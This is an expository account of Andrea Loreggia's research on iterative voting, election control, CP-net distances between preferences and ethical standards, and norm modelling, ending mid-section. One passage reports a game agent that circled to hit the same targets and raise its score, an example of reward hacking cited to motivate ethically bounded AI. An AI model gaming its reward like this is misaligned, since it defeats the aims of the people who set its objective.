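# Andrea Loreggia: from preference research at Padova to the University of Brescia

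## Training at Padova and the doctoral research on voting

Andrea Loreggia, an Italian computer scientist at the University of Brescia, works on artificial intelligence. Loreggia first studied voting, specifically how a computer can combine many people's preferences into one decision and how people can sway that decision in their favor. After the doctorate, Loreggia worked on CP-nets, a compact way to represent conditional preferences, and on comparing what a person wants with what an ethical or legal standard requires.

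The dates below come from the Università degli Studi di Brescia's *Verbale* (2024), the minutes of a committee that met on 11 November 2024 to consider Loreggia for promotion.

- 2010: bachelor's degree in computer science, University of Padova
- 2012: master's degree in computer science, University of Padova
- 2013: three-month internship, IBM Research, Yorktown Heights, New York
- 2016: doctorate in mathematical sciences (computer science track), University of Padova
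- 2016–2019: postdoctoral researcher, University of Padova
- 2020–2021: research associate, European University Institute, Florence
- From 2022: tenure-track researcher, University of Brescia

Loreggia wrote repeatedly with Francesca Rossi, K. Brent Venable and Nicholas Mattei. Rossi, then a professor at Padova and later IBM's global leader for AI ethics, supervised Loreggia's doctorate. Venable, who worked at Tulane University in New Orleans and at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, co-wrote the papers on iterative voting and election control. Mattei built PrefLib, a public library of real preference data, with Toby Walsh of the Australian research institute NICTA. Loreggia ran experiments on that data well before the first joint papers with Mattei, which the dblp publication list *Andrea Loreggia* dates to 2018. The preference-reasoning group at the University of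 Padova worked between computer science and economics, and its collaborators abroad included Venable and Walsh.

Loreggia's doctoral thesis, *Iterative Voting, Control and Sentiment Analysis*, has three parts, all joint work. One covers voters who change their ballots, another covers organisers who interfere with an election, and the last applies a voting rule to opinions in online text.

### Preference orders and voting rules

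A preference order ranks options from best to worst. It may leave some pairs unranked, though in the two parts of the thesis about elections every voter ranks every candidate. A voting rule uses many people's preference orders to choose one winner. Plurality counts only first places. Veto gives a point to every candidate except the one ranked last, and k-approval gives a point to each of the top k. The Borda count uses the whole ranking. With m candidates, first place earns m − 1 points, second place m − 2, and so on down to zero for last place. These are all positional scoring rules, because the points a candidate gets from each voter depend only on the candidate's position in that voter's ranking.

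Candidates can also be compared head to head. The Condorcet winner is the candidate who beats every other candidate in a majority vote between the two. Some elections have none. No positional scoring rule always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, but Copeland and maximin, two rules based on pairwise contests, always do.

In an election with eight voters and three candidates, three voters rank a > b > c, three rank b > c > a, and two rank c > b > a. Alphabetical order breaks ties. Under plurality, a and b get three votes each and c gets two, so a wins on the tie-break, although five of the eight voters rank a last. If one of the two c-voters switches to b, then b wins with four votes to three for a and one for c, and that voter prefers b to a. No voter can gain by switching again, because the a-voters have no better vote than a, the b-voters already have their first choice, and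 the remaining c-voter cannot elect c alone. The insincere vote has produced a much better winner, since b is the Condorcet winner, beating a 5–3 and c 6–2, and also the Borda winner, with 11 points against 7 for c and 6 for a.

### Iterative voting

Most of the literature treats an insincere ballot as an attack. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s established that no reasonable voting rule is immune to such ballots when there are three or more candidates, and researchers looked for rules under which finding a successful manipulation would take an impractical amount of computation. Iterative voting instead accepts strategic changes as part of the process. Voters see the current result and may change their ballots one at a time, until nobody wants to. Grandi, Loreggia and colleagues (2013), in *Restricted Manipulation in Iterative Voting*, give the scheduling site Doodle as an everyday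 example, since participants can revise their chosen time slots as often as they like.

However, the process may never end. Omer Lev and Jeffrey Rosenschein had already shown that if voters may submit whatever ballot serves them best, most voting rules can fail to settle. Loreggia gives an example under the Copeland rule, which scores each candidate by pairwise wins minus pairwise losses. Voter 1 ranks c > b > a and voter 2 ranks a > c > b, with alphabetical tie-breaking. Only c wins a pairwise contest (against b), so c wins. Voter 2 then submits a > b > c, which turns every contest into a tie and elects a. Voter 1 answers with b > c > a and elects b. Voter 2 returns to their original ballot, which elects a again. Voter 1 then returns to theirs, which elects c and brings the election back to where it started.

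The remedy that Loreggia and the co-authors proposed was to limit what a voter may do. They studied two moves:

- **Second-chance.** A voter who ranks the current winner third or lower moves the second choice to the top of the ballot.
- **Best-upgrade.** The voter considers only candidates who stand above the current winner on the ballot, and moves to the top the favourite among those whom the change would elect.

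In the eight-voter election, both moves lead the c-voter to b. Both also require little information. A voter using second-chance needs to know only who is winning, while best-upgrade requires the candidates' scores or, under Copeland and maximin, the results of the pairwise contests.

Second-chance always ends, under any voting rule, because each voter can use it only once. Best-upgrade also ends under positional scoring rules. The voter lifts a candidate who was already above the current winner, so the current winner keeps the same place and points on that ballot. A new winner must therefore have more points, or equal points and a better place in the tie-break order. Points are limited, so the process must stop. A similar argument covers Copeland and maximin.

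It does not work for the single transferable vote (STV), which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices. In 2013 Grandi and colleagues could report only that every STV election they simulated had settled. By the time of the thesis, Loreggia had a counterexample with six voters and five candidates, in which the election cycles through four ballot profiles when voters move in a fixed order. In the simulations, the next move had instead gone to the voter who had most often wanted to change their ballot but had to wait.

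Grandi and colleagues tested whether the final winner was better than the first one, mainly by measuring Condorcet efficiency, the share of elections with a Condorcet winner in which the rule elects that candidate. They generated 10,000 such elections with five candidates and 20 to 100 voters, with every ranking equally likely. Iteration clearly improved plurality and took STV above 95%, but it did not improve the Borda count. Best-upgrade helped more than second-chance.

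Tests on random ballots exaggerate the method's benefit, though. In the thesis, Loreggia repeated the exercise with correlated ballots in two settings: ten voters choosing among 25 options, as in a Doodle poll, and 500 voters choosing among five candidates, as in a political election. The gain was noticeable in the poll and minimal in the election. When he sampled ballots from real data on films, skating and sushi, voters agreed so much that anyone changed a ballot in only about 5 to 10 elections out of 10,000. The results therefore support iteration mainly for small groups with many options and little agreement. They also depend on voters starting out honest and looking one step ahead. A voter who could work out the whole sequence might lie in the first round, and Loreggia leaves open how hard that calculation would be.

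### Election control by replacement

Election control is an organiser's attempt to change the winner by adding, deleting or replacing candidates or votes. Loreggia studied it alongside iterative voting in a 2012 master's thesis, which won the 2013 Leonardo Lesmo prize of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence. A single-author article with the same title, *Iterative voting and multi-mode control in preference aggregation*, followed in 2014. It gives results for the plurality and Copeland voting rules when an organiser must add and delete in equal numbers, and examines whether such an organiser could disrupt an iterative vote that would otherwise settle.

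The doctoral work, with Nina Narodytska, Rossi, Venable and Walsh, developed this into a full study of replacement. Replacement matters in practice because, if everybody knows how many candidates or voters there should be, an organiser who adds one has to remove one. The organiser has a budget k and a reserve of extra candidates (or votes). The problem is to decide whether the organiser can make a particular candidate win, or make a particular candidate lose, by removing at most k and adding the same number from the reserve.

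In the vocabulary of the field, a rule is vulnerable if a polynomial-time algorithm answers the question, and resistant if the question is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows such an algorithm. These are the thesis's results, with m for the number of candidates:

| Organiser's aim and method | Plurality | Veto | Borda | Approval | k-approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a candidate win by replacing votes | vulnerable | vulnerable | resistant | resistant | resistant for 2 < k < m − 2 |
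| Make a candidate lose by replacing votes | vulnerable | vulnerable | vulnerable | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| Make a candidate win by replacing candidates | resistant | resistant | resistant | vulnerable | resistant |
| Make a candidate lose by replacing candidates | resistant | resistant | vulnerable | vulnerable | resistant |

Some of the hardness results follow from older ones. Researchers already knew, for example, that it is hard to make someone win under plurality by deleting candidates. If the reserve holds k dummy candidates whom every voter ranks last, the organiser can replace each deleted candidate with a harmless dummy, so a fast method for replacement would also be a fast method for deletion.

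Borda is unusual in that forcing a candidate to lose by replacing other candidates is computationally easy. A candidate's Borda points on a ballot are the number of candidates ranked below them. Adding or removing a candidate therefore changes the gap between two others by an amount that does not depend on who else is running, so the organiser can rank the possible swaps by that amount and choose the best. This method does not work for plurality, because deleting a candidate passes each of their votes to the next remaining candidate on the ballot, so the effect of one deletion depends on which other candidates are deleted.

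Because NP-hardness concerns the worst case, Loreggia also ran tests on PrefLib data, including sushi rankings from 5,000 people and T-shirt rankings from NICTA staff. The main tests used 1,000 sampled elections at a time, each with 10 or 25 voters, five candidates and up to five more in reserve, and a program searched through the possible swaps. Veto is resistant in theory, but the organiser could change the result in almost every election. Plurality was harder to control. Allowing replacement raised the number of elections the organiser could overturn by about 9% in one comparison and 7% in another, compared with around 0.3% and 0.2% for adding alone or deleting alone.

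These tests measure how often a successful swap exists more than how hard it is to find one. With five candidates and five reserves, there are at most a few hundred swaps to try, so even a problem that becomes intractable at scale is easy to solve. In the experimental chapter, Loreggia describes Borda as hard to control in practice because successful swaps become rare as the number of candidates grows, but in the conclusion he treats the same tests as confirmation that it is easy to control. The theorem is compatible with both readings because it concerns how fast an organiser can find out whether a successful swap exists, not how often one exists.

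### A Borda count for opinions in text

The last part of the thesis, joint work with Umberto Grandi, Rossi and Vijay Saraswat of IBM Research, applies voting theory to sentiment analysis, the automatic sorting of posts and reviews into positive, negative and neutral. Counting positive posts works well enough for a single product, but Loreggia and the co-authors argued that it fails when people compare several.

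Their example has 35 people writing about two election candidates, Ann and Bob. Twenty like both and prefer Ann. Ten like Bob and dislike Ann. Five dislike both but prefer Ann. A count of positive posts puts Bob ahead 30–20, but Ann would win a vote 25–10. The results differ because the count leaves out which candidate each person prefers.

The proposed rule keeps both kinds of information. Each person's opinions become a set of liked items, a set of disliked items and a set of neutral ones, with whatever ranking the text reveals inside the liked and disliked sets. A liked item c then earns

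α₁ × (liked items below c) + α₂ × (liked items not comparable with c) + α₃ × (neutral items) + α₄.

A disliked item loses points by the mirror-image formula, which counts the disliked items above it. Neutral and unmentioned items get zero. With the weights Loreggia used in the experiments (2, 1, 1 and 2), Ann scores 50 and Bob 40. The rule reduces to the Borda count if everyone likes and fully ranks every item, and to a count of positive opinions if nobody ranks or dislikes anything and α₂ equals α₃. Each person's scores are added to the totals separately, so a computer can update the totals as new posts arrive.

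Using the extra information produced a different winner from the positive count in about 30% of cases with two candidates and up to 90 voters. In randomly generated profiles with ten voters and up to 100 candidates, the figure exceeded 60%.

The 30% figure needs correcting because Loreggia describes the new rule as equivalent to majority voting when there are two candidates, and with these weights it is not. A voter who likes one candidate and dislikes the other separates them by four points, while a voter who likes both separates them by two. If three voters like both and prefer Ann, and two like only Bob, Bob wins 10–8 even though a majority prefers Ann. For a large electorate with all six possible ballots equally likely, the positive count disagrees with majority voting about 30% of the time, but with the weighted rule only about 20%. The argument still holds at the lower figure. A larger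 limitation is that all the profiles were artificial. The experiments assume that software can already extract the comparisons from text, and disagreement between two methods does not by itself show which one a company's customers would endorse.

### The IBM internship

During his 2013 internship at IBM Research, Loreggia worked with Yuri Malitsky, Horst Samulowitz and Saraswat on automatically choosing which program, or solver, to run on a given problem. Many hard computing tasks have dozens of solvers, and none is best on every instance. One such task is satisfiability (SAT), in which a solver looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Automatic selection usually depends on numerical features of the problem, which experts design by hand for each type of task. The group looked for a way to choose solvers without these hand-designed features.

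Their solution was to turn the problem into an image. IBM's patent text, *Deep learning for algorithm portfolios*, describes a system that reads the problem file character by character and replaces each character, including spaces and line breaks, with its numerical code. It arranges the N codes in a square with sides of √N, treats each code as a shade of grey, and shrinks the image to a standard size such as 128 × 128 pixels. A convolutional neural network, the type common in image recognition, then gives each solver a score between 0 and 1 for whether it will finish within the time limit, and the system runs the solver with the highest score. In a variant, an existing selection method uses the network's outputs as features.

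The tests covered 29 solvers on about 800 industrial, more than 2,200 random and about 730 hand-crafted SAT problems, and 22 solvers on almost 1,500 constraint problems such as timetabling. In *Deep Learning for Algorithm Portfolios*, a paper at the AAAI conference, Loreggia, Malitsky and colleagues (2016) report significantly better performance than the single best solver across several problem domains. This is easier than beating a selector with expert-designed features, but the system had no knowledge of what the files meant. It is somewhat surprising that the method works, because shrinking can reduce an image from 300 megabytes to 16 kilobytes, and renumbering the variables of a SAT problem changes the picture without changing the problem. The inventors attribute the result to repeated patterns in the problem files, enough of which survive the shrinking to tell one kind of problem from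 another.

IBM patented the method in 2017, according to *Andrea Loreggia*, a short biography on Underline, a site for conference talks. The Brescia minutes list Loreggia as holder of the patent, US 9547821, and IBM as its assignee, the party that owns the rights.

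## Comparing a person's preferences with ethical priorities

After the doctorate, Loreggia stayed at Padova as a postdoctoral researcher on a project about ethical principles in AI systems, funded by the Future of Life Institute. The thesis was about combining many people's preferences into one decision. The new work, mostly with Rossi, Mattei and Venable, compared one person's preferences with a standard that the person may not share. For example, a car that learns its driver's preferences may learn that the driver likes to go as fast as possible, even if that means running over small animals. A program that helps a hiring committee may learn preferences that conflict with diversity laws. These systems wouldn't be much use if they ignored the preferences, but they shouldn't simply follow them either, so they need a way to measure how far the preferences depart from the standard.

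In *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017) proposed representing a person's preferences and an ethical theory in the same form, since both put possible decisions in order of priority. They also took from the economist Amartya Sen the idea that morality ranks preference orderings themselves. They suggested choosing one ordering as the moral reference and ranking a person's ordering by its distance from that reference, with closer being better.

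They considered several formats. Hard constraints, which an action either satisfies or breaks, suit duty-based ethics such as Kant's. Weighted constraints, which add up costs, suit utilitarianism. CP-nets suit theories that rank options without putting numbers on them, and let the ranking depend on context. The three researchers were wary of training a model on examples of moral dilemmas, because the model might be unable to explain its judgements and would pick up any bias in the examples. They also admitted that CP-nets cannot represent every ordering, and that working out which of two options is better can take too long in an emergency.

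### CP-nets and the distance between them

A CP-net (conditional preference network) describes each option by its features. For each feature, a table shows which value the person prefers, given the values of the features it depends on and all else being equal. One option beats another if changing one feature at a time, always to a less preferred value, leads from the first to the second. If no such sequence exists in either direction, the net leaves the pair unranked. Loreggia and co-authors worked with acyclic nets, in which no feature depends on itself through other features.

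In this example, a meal has two features, the main course and the wine. Net A ranks fish above meat, white wine above red with fish, and red above white with meat. This puts all four meals in a single order: fish-white > fish-red > meat-red > meat-white. Net B ranks fish above meat and red above white with either main course. Fish-red is then the best meal and meat-white the worst, but fish-white and meat-red stay unranked because each is better than the other on one feature.

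The Kendall tau distance counts the pairs of options on which two preference orders disagree. Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, extended it with a penalty p for each pair that one net ranks and the other leaves open. With p = 0.5, the two nets compare as follows:

| Pair of meals | Better in net A | Better in net B | Adds to distance |
|---|---|---|---|
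| fish-white, fish-red | fish-white | fish-red | 1 |
| fish-white, meat-red | fish-white | unranked | 0.5 |
| fish-white, meat-white | fish-white | fish-white | 0 |
| fish-red, meat-red | fish-red | fish-red | 0 |
| fish-red, meat-white | fish-red | fish-red | 0 |
| meat-red, meat-white | meat-red | meat-red | 0 |

Dividing 1.5 by 6, the number of pairs that at least one of the nets ranks, gives a distance of 0.25. The definition requires 0.5 ≤ p < 1, and the experiments all used 0.5. A penalty below 0.5 would break the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Suppose two nets rank x and y in opposite orders and a third leaves them unranked. The direct distance between the opposed nets is 1, and the distance through the third is 2p, which is less than 1 if p is below 0.5.

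Counting like this soon becomes impractical. Ten yes/no features give 1,024 outcomes and 523,776 pairs, although the net may need only a few dozen table rows. Each extra feature doubles the number of outcomes and roughly quadruples the number of pairs. For CP-nets in general, Loreggia and colleagues argue that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even check whether the distance is zero. That check is easy for the acyclic nets they use, because the distance is zero only if the tables match. The full count is only conjectured to be hard for these nets.

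### Two approximations

The 2018 paper presents two ways to use the tables to estimate the distance without listing the outcomes. Both pad the tables so that each feature has the same parents (the features it depends on) in both nets, and then find the rows that differ. The two methods give these rows different weights.

O-CPD requires a single order of the features that works for both nets, with no feature depending on a later one. It turns each net into a complete ranking by the same recipe, comparing options on the earliest feature first, and takes the Kendall tau distance between the two rankings. A formula gives the result directly. With m yes/no features, a differing row for a feature with k parents and f features after it adds

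2^(f + m − 1 − k)

inversions, out of a maximum of 2^(m − 1) × (2^m − 1). I-CPD does not need the shared order. It replaces f with the number of features that depend directly on the one in question.

Nets A and B differ in one row, the wine to drink with fish. O-CPD gives 1 inversion out of 6, or about 0.17, compared with the exact 0.25. It misses the half point because a complete ranking has to put fish-white and meat-red in some order, and here that order is the same for both nets. The effect of changing one row depends heavily on which feature it affects. If another net differed from net A only in ranking meat above fish, O-CPD and the exact distance would both be 4 out of 6.

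Loreggia and co-authors had no real data, so they tested the approximations on randomly generated nets, 1,000 for each size from two to nine features. They took three nets at a time and checked whether each approximation agreed with the exact distance about which of two nets was closer to the third. O-CPD was wrong in about 9% of cases and I-CPD in about 13%. For a pair of nets with nine features, the exact distance took about 33 seconds to compute and the approximations took 27 milliseconds.

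The paper also reports that the average error is never more than 10%. This probably understates the error, because the formula as printed averages signed errors, so overestimates cancel underestimates. In later tests by the same four researchers, I-CPD was off by about 0.04 to 0.06 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, for nets with three to seven features.

Loreggia and colleagues also prove a result about groups in which each member has a CP-net and the members vote on one feature at a time by plurality. The outcome they choose is the one that would win in the nearest imaginary election in which everyone agrees, with distance measured by O-CPD.

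### CPMetric

The same team then trained a neural network to estimate the exact distance. *CPMETRIC* (Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues, 2018) describes a Siamese network, which passes two inputs through matching encoders and compares the results. The network receives each CP-net as a matrix that encodes which features depend on which (the normalised Laplacian of the dependency graph) and a table of preferred values. The table has a row for each feature and a column for every combination of values of the remaining features. The network outputs either a distance between 0 and 1 or one of ten intervals on that scale.

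For each size from three to seven features, the team generated 1,000 random nets, set aside a tenth for testing, and trained on pairs drawn from the rest, with the exact distance as the right answer. They repeated this with ten different splits. Above three features, each training set had about 800,000 examples. (With three features there are only 488 different nets.) In some versions they first trained the encoders to compress and reconstruct CP-nets. The results for one of those versions were:

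| Features | F-score for choosing the interval | Average error in distance, CPMetric | Average error in distance, I-CPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.042 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.024 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.026 | 0.046 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 7 | 0.69 | 0.025 | 0.037 |

The F-score measures accuracy, with a maximum of 1, and random guessing would score about 0.19. CPMetric was also faster, taking 0.14 milliseconds per comparison with seven features, compared with 4.65 for I-CPD.

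The advantage in accuracy narrows as the nets grow, though. With seven features, both methods missed by an average of 0.33 intervals when choosing an interval. The network's input table also doubles in width with every added feature, which loses some of the compactness that made CP-nets attractive. Distances between random nets cluster in the middle of the scale, so the examples included few pairs of nets that were nearly alike. A system that checks whether somebody's preferences are close enough to an ethical standard would need to be reliable for such pairs. The team tried balancing the examples, but the results got worse.

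*Metric Learning for Value Alignment*, by Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, uses CPMetric to decide whether a course of action is closer to a user's preferences or to ethical constraints, each of the three being represented by its own net. They report that CPMetric speeds up the computation and stays accurate, again on generated nets. dblp lists the paper among those of an AI safety workshop in Macao in August 2019.

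### A decision procedure, and ethically bounded AI

In *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018), Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and Venable turned the distance into a procedure for making decisions. Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, describe how it works:

1. Write one CP-net for the person's preferences and another for the ethical priorities.
2. Measure the distance between the two nets.
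3. If the distance is within a threshold, follow the person's preferences. The favourite option is quick to find in an acyclic net: start with the features that depend on nothing, and pick the best value of each feature in turn.
4. If the distance is too large, search the person's ordering for a satisfactory compromise. A second threshold, on the distance between individual decisions, settles what counts as one.

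The four researchers report that conforming to the ethical principles does not significantly reduce the quality of the decision, judged by the person's own preferences. This result is encouraging for users, but it does not measure how ethical the decisions are. In a set of slides, Rossi had outlined a stricter scheme in which the moral order takes priority and preferences decide only where they are consistent with it. The thresholds give the user more freedom than that scheme does, and so protect the ethical standard less.

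One weakness is that step 3 tests the whole ordering, not the option the person is about to get. Suppose there are ten features, the last depends on the other nine, and the person's net differs from the ethical one only in the row that gives the preference for the last feature when the other nine have their best values. O-CPD puts the distance at 1 in 523,776, which would pass almost any threshold. But that row decides the person's favourite option, so the system would approve an option that the ethical net ranks below its own best, such as one in which the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

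Rossi and Mattei wrote the ethically bounded AI proposal without Loreggia, but cite the joint CP-net papers. They worry that AI systems can reach a goal in ways nobody wanted, like the agent in a boat-racing game that circled and hit the same targets repeatedly to raise its score. They therefore propose that ethical priorities set the limits within which a system searches for the best solution. The CP-net procedure is one of their two examples. The other, by Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf, Mattei and Rossi, learns the limits from cases, such as films that a parent marks as suitable or unsuitable for a child.

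Rossi and Mattei want future systems to be able to combine the two approaches, for instance with written rules for the limits and learned behaviour for the goal. They leave open how to measure the distance between written rules and learned behaviour. Loreggia's measure cannot do this because it requires both to be CP-nets. In the 2019 workshop paper, Loreggia and his three co-authors later described their work as part of ethically bounded AI.

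### Objections to encoding ethics as an ordering

The method takes the ethical net as given, so someone must supply it. Rossi and Loreggia (2019), in *Preferences and Ethical Priorities*, say that one advantage of keeping preferences and ethical principles separate is that different agents can provide them. This works well where there is a recognised authority, such as a doctor whose dietary advice constrains a patient's food preferences, but it does not help where authorities or cultures disagree. Rossi and Mattei treat that as an open question, and want researchers from other disciplines and the affected users and communities to have a say. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes a related argument, that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles and that all relevant stakeholders negotiate and agree upon. That supports keeping the standard apart from the user's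 preferences, but the stakeholders still have to work out what the standard should be.

Another possibility is to compute the standard from many people's CP-nets. *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets* (Ali, Ogundare and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler distance, which counts only pairs of outcomes that differ in a single feature. The two meal nets disagree on one of the four such pairs. A net with complete tables always ranks these pairs, so the distance needs no penalty. Finding the best consensus net takes exponential time in general. If no feature depends on more than one other, a simple, faster method is to pick, for each feature, the individual table that disagrees least with everybody else's. The total disagreement is then at most a third higher than the best possible.

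A consensus of preferences is not automatically an ethical standard. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (2025) distinguishes a compromise of this kind from a "middle ground", which keeps some agreement among all stakeholders but may not be enough to make a decision.

It is less clear that people have stable moral preferences to encode. In 2017, Loreggia, Rossi and Venable suggested handling uncertainty with probabilistic CP-nets, which spread probability over several orderings. They also suggested treating moral learning as a process that ends when one ordering becomes certain, which assumes that there is one to find. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that a person may hold several priorities, each with its own authority. Someone who wants both to save as many people as possible and to protect their family may have no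 settled answer when choosing between a thousand strangers and their mother. They cite earlier studies in which people found such comparisons difficult and gave unstable answers. In their own simulations, forcing an answer could distort what the system learned, and letting people report indecision could make learning considerably faster.

A CP-net can leave pairs of options unranked, but it does not distinguish a person who is torn between two options from one who does not care which happens. The distance applies the same penalty in both cases.

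Flanigan and Si also point out that some priorities concern a whole policy and cannot be broken down into separate cases. This is a problem for one of the 2018 paper's own examples, diversity in hiring, because whether choosing a particular candidate helps depends on whom else the organisation hires. A CP-net over individual candidates cannot express this dependence, although a net over complete sets of hires might.

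Finally, I think a single number clearly hides which disagreements matter. Suppose the ethical net ranks careful driving above reckless driving and a quiet road above a noisy one, with neither feature depending on the other. A driver who prefers reckless driving and quiet roads is at a distance of 3 out of 6, and so is one who prefers careful driving and noisy roads. O-CPD gives the first driver 4 out of 6 and the second 2 if the calculation puts driving style first, but it reverses the scores if the road comes first.

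The measure penalises people for harmless tastes even when the standard leaves out the roads. If the ethical net ranks only careful driving above reckless driving, a careful driver who likes quiet roads is still at a distance of 0.3, because the driver ranks three pairs that the standard does not rank.

The calculation already identifies the table rows that differ, so a system could easily show them to someone instead of reporting only the total. Deciding how much each row matters is harder, because CP-nets are designed to avoid numbers. *Ethics2vec* gives the example of a human life and the cost of a treatment, which have no common unit, but argues that aligning human and artificial values still requires a common space with a metric.

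*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2018 decision procedure, but gives ethical principles no weights in advance and attaches weights only to the facts of the case. In its example, a patient refuses medication from a care robot, so the principle of acting for the patient's good conflicts with respect for autonomy. With the risk of harm weighted at 7 and the patient's reluctance at 9, the program slightly favours respecting the refusal, but it presents both solutions to a human operator, who can overrule it. The threshold procedure has no such step, so the user may never learn that there was a conflict.

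Loreggia continued to work with CP-nets. *How to model contrary-to-duty with GCP-nets* (Loreggia, Calegari and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach from preferences to duties.

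## Norms, human moral judgement, and fast and slow decisions

At the European University Institute, Loreggia worked with the legal scholar Giovanni Sartor on what people should do after they have broken a rule. During the same years, Loreggia continued to work with Rossi and Mattei on two other lines of research, whose first papers list the institute as Loreggia's affiliation. One is about when people find it acceptable to break a rule. The other, which Venable also joined, is about when a machine should stop to reason instead of acting on experience.

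### Duties that apply after a breach

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies once somebody has broken another duty. In *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020), Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues take their example from an imaginary town of cat lovers. In a simplified version, there must be no fence around a house, but if there is one, it must be white. Contracts contain such duties too. A seller must deliver sound goods, and a seller who delivers defective ones must replace them.

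Standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of duty, has trouble with the white fence. It counts something as obligatory if it is true in every perfect world, where all is as it should be. Perfect worlds contain no fences, so a white fence cannot be obligatory. Rewording the rule as "there is no fence, or it is white" doesn't help, because "there is no fence, or it is black" is also true in every perfect world. The logic only separates perfect worlds from imperfect ones, and a fence of any colour makes a world imperfect.

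A CP-net can rank the imperfect worlds. One table ranks no fence above a fence, all else being equal. Another ranks white above other colours when there is a fence. Together they put no fence first, a white fence second and a fence of another colour last. The second table also needs an entry for houses without a fence, and the sensible entry is indifference between colours. If that entry is blank, the net leaves "no fence, not white" and "white fence" unranked.

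Sartor, Rossi, the logician Emiliano Lorini and the other co-authors used a version of CP-nets that allows indifference, which let them distinguish explicit permission from the absence of a rule. The town explicitly allows cats, so two situations that differ only in whether a resident keeps a cat are equally good. It has no rule about bobcats, so two situations that differ only in whether a resident keeps a bobcat are not comparable. The mayor thinks a resident should have asked before keeping one, and the resident disagrees. The net shows that no rule covers bobcats, but it cannot settle whether the resident needed to ask.

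Calegari and colleagues prove that any consistent set of duties and permissions in their restricted language translates into a CP-net without loss. Each duty must concern a single fact, so the language cannot directly express a contractual duty to either repair the goods or refund the price after a breach. A computer could use the net to detect contradictory rules, although this can be very slow for large nets. The researchers called the work a preliminary exploration and did not test it on real legislation.

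Reading duties as preferences also commits the lawmaker to comparisons they may not have intended. In the full example, the town forbids dogs, requires a fence where there is a dog, and forbids a fence where there isn't. A household with a needless fence and no dog breaks one rule, as does a household with a dog and a proper fence. The net ranks the first household higher, because "no dogs" now means that having no dog is better whatever else is true.

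The same five researchers published the 2022 journal article on contrary-to-duty obligations. dblp lists a second article from that year, by Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor alone, on a logic of duty that uses all-else-equal preferences.

### When people accept rule-breaking

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied the rule against cutting in line, which almost everybody knows. They wrote 25 short scenarios, 12 set in a deli, seven in a line for a bathroom and six at airport security. In one, a customer eating soup has dropped a spoon and wants another. In others, a diabetic urgently needs sugar, somebody is about to vomit, or a traveller's flight leaves in 20 minutes.

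The researchers recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant saw the scenarios for one location and said, yes or no, whether it was acceptable to cut the line. They also rated, from −50 (a lot worse off) to +50 (a lot better off), the effect on:

- the first, middle and last person in line
- everybody in line taken together
- the person cutting in
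- people in general, if everyone in that situation cut in

The last question was how likely the scenario was. Half the participants gave their verdicts before the ratings and half after, and the order made no detectable difference.

Approval varied by degrees from one scenario to the next, which fits neither a flat ban on cutting in nor a ban with an exception for people who don't want the main service (a spoon, say, rather than a sandwich). A flat ban would have produced low approval everywhere, and the exception would have split the scenarios into two clear groups. Of all the ratings, "what if everyone did this?" correlated most strongly with the verdict, while the benefit to the person cutting in had no detectable effect.

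Awad and colleagues interpret this through the theory that people think in two ways, quickly by rule or habit and slowly by deliberation. Earlier psychologists had mostly treated slow moral thinking as calculating consequences. The new study adds a second kind, in which people consider what everybody could agree to. Judgements about the airport also differed sharply from those about the deli and the bathroom, which the researchers take as a sign that location alone sometimes determines people's judgement.

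The correlation with "what if everyone did this?" is good evidence that people care about more than the immediate consequences. The evidence about speed is weaker because it comes from ratings and verdicts, not response times, and the researchers accept that more work is needed to confirm that answering this question requires slow thinking. The airport result is also ambiguous. The four reasons for cutting in line were different at each location, so the gap may be due to the reasons and not the place.

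They then extended CP-nets to fit the data. An ordinary CP-net can represent only features that somebody has preferences about. Their extension, the SEP-net, has scenario variables (the location and the reason for cutting in), evaluation variables (the estimated effects on people) and preference variables (the verdict). A direct link from scenario to verdict represents a fast judgement, such as "not at an airport", while a link through the estimates represents a slow one.

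A SEP-net is a natural way to add context, but it doesn't capture the study's main finding. Once the scenario and the estimates are fixed, it ranks "yes" above "no" or the reverse, so it can describe one person's judgement but not what share of a group will approve. The researchers used the data to decide which variables to link, and did not test the net's predictions on new scenarios. They also present the work as a study of what people think is right rather than what is right, so it does not supply the ethical standard that the CP-net distance requires. The journal version appeared in 2024, according to dblp.

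A machine could also learn such exceptions by watching people. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, give the example of a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency. Their method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards and penalties that would explain observed behaviour. It learns both hard constraints and soft ones, which people will break despite a penalty. The constraints can attach to places, actions or features of places, so the system can apply what it learns in one environment to another.

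*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), by the same six researchers, combines learned constraints with a model of how people weigh competing aims. Demonstrations can show how much people must stand to gain before they break a rule, but not whether they were right to break it. Loreggia and co-authors reused this combination of a constrained environment and a psychological model of choice to test the fast and slow architecture.

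### One decision, step by step

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020) proposed drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of human thought, in which System 1 is quick and intuitive and System 2 is slow and deliberate. They listed common sense, adaptability and causal reasoning among the abilities that AI then lacked, and hoped that machines organised in a similar way might gain them. They also asked whether particular ethical theories belong to one system or the other.

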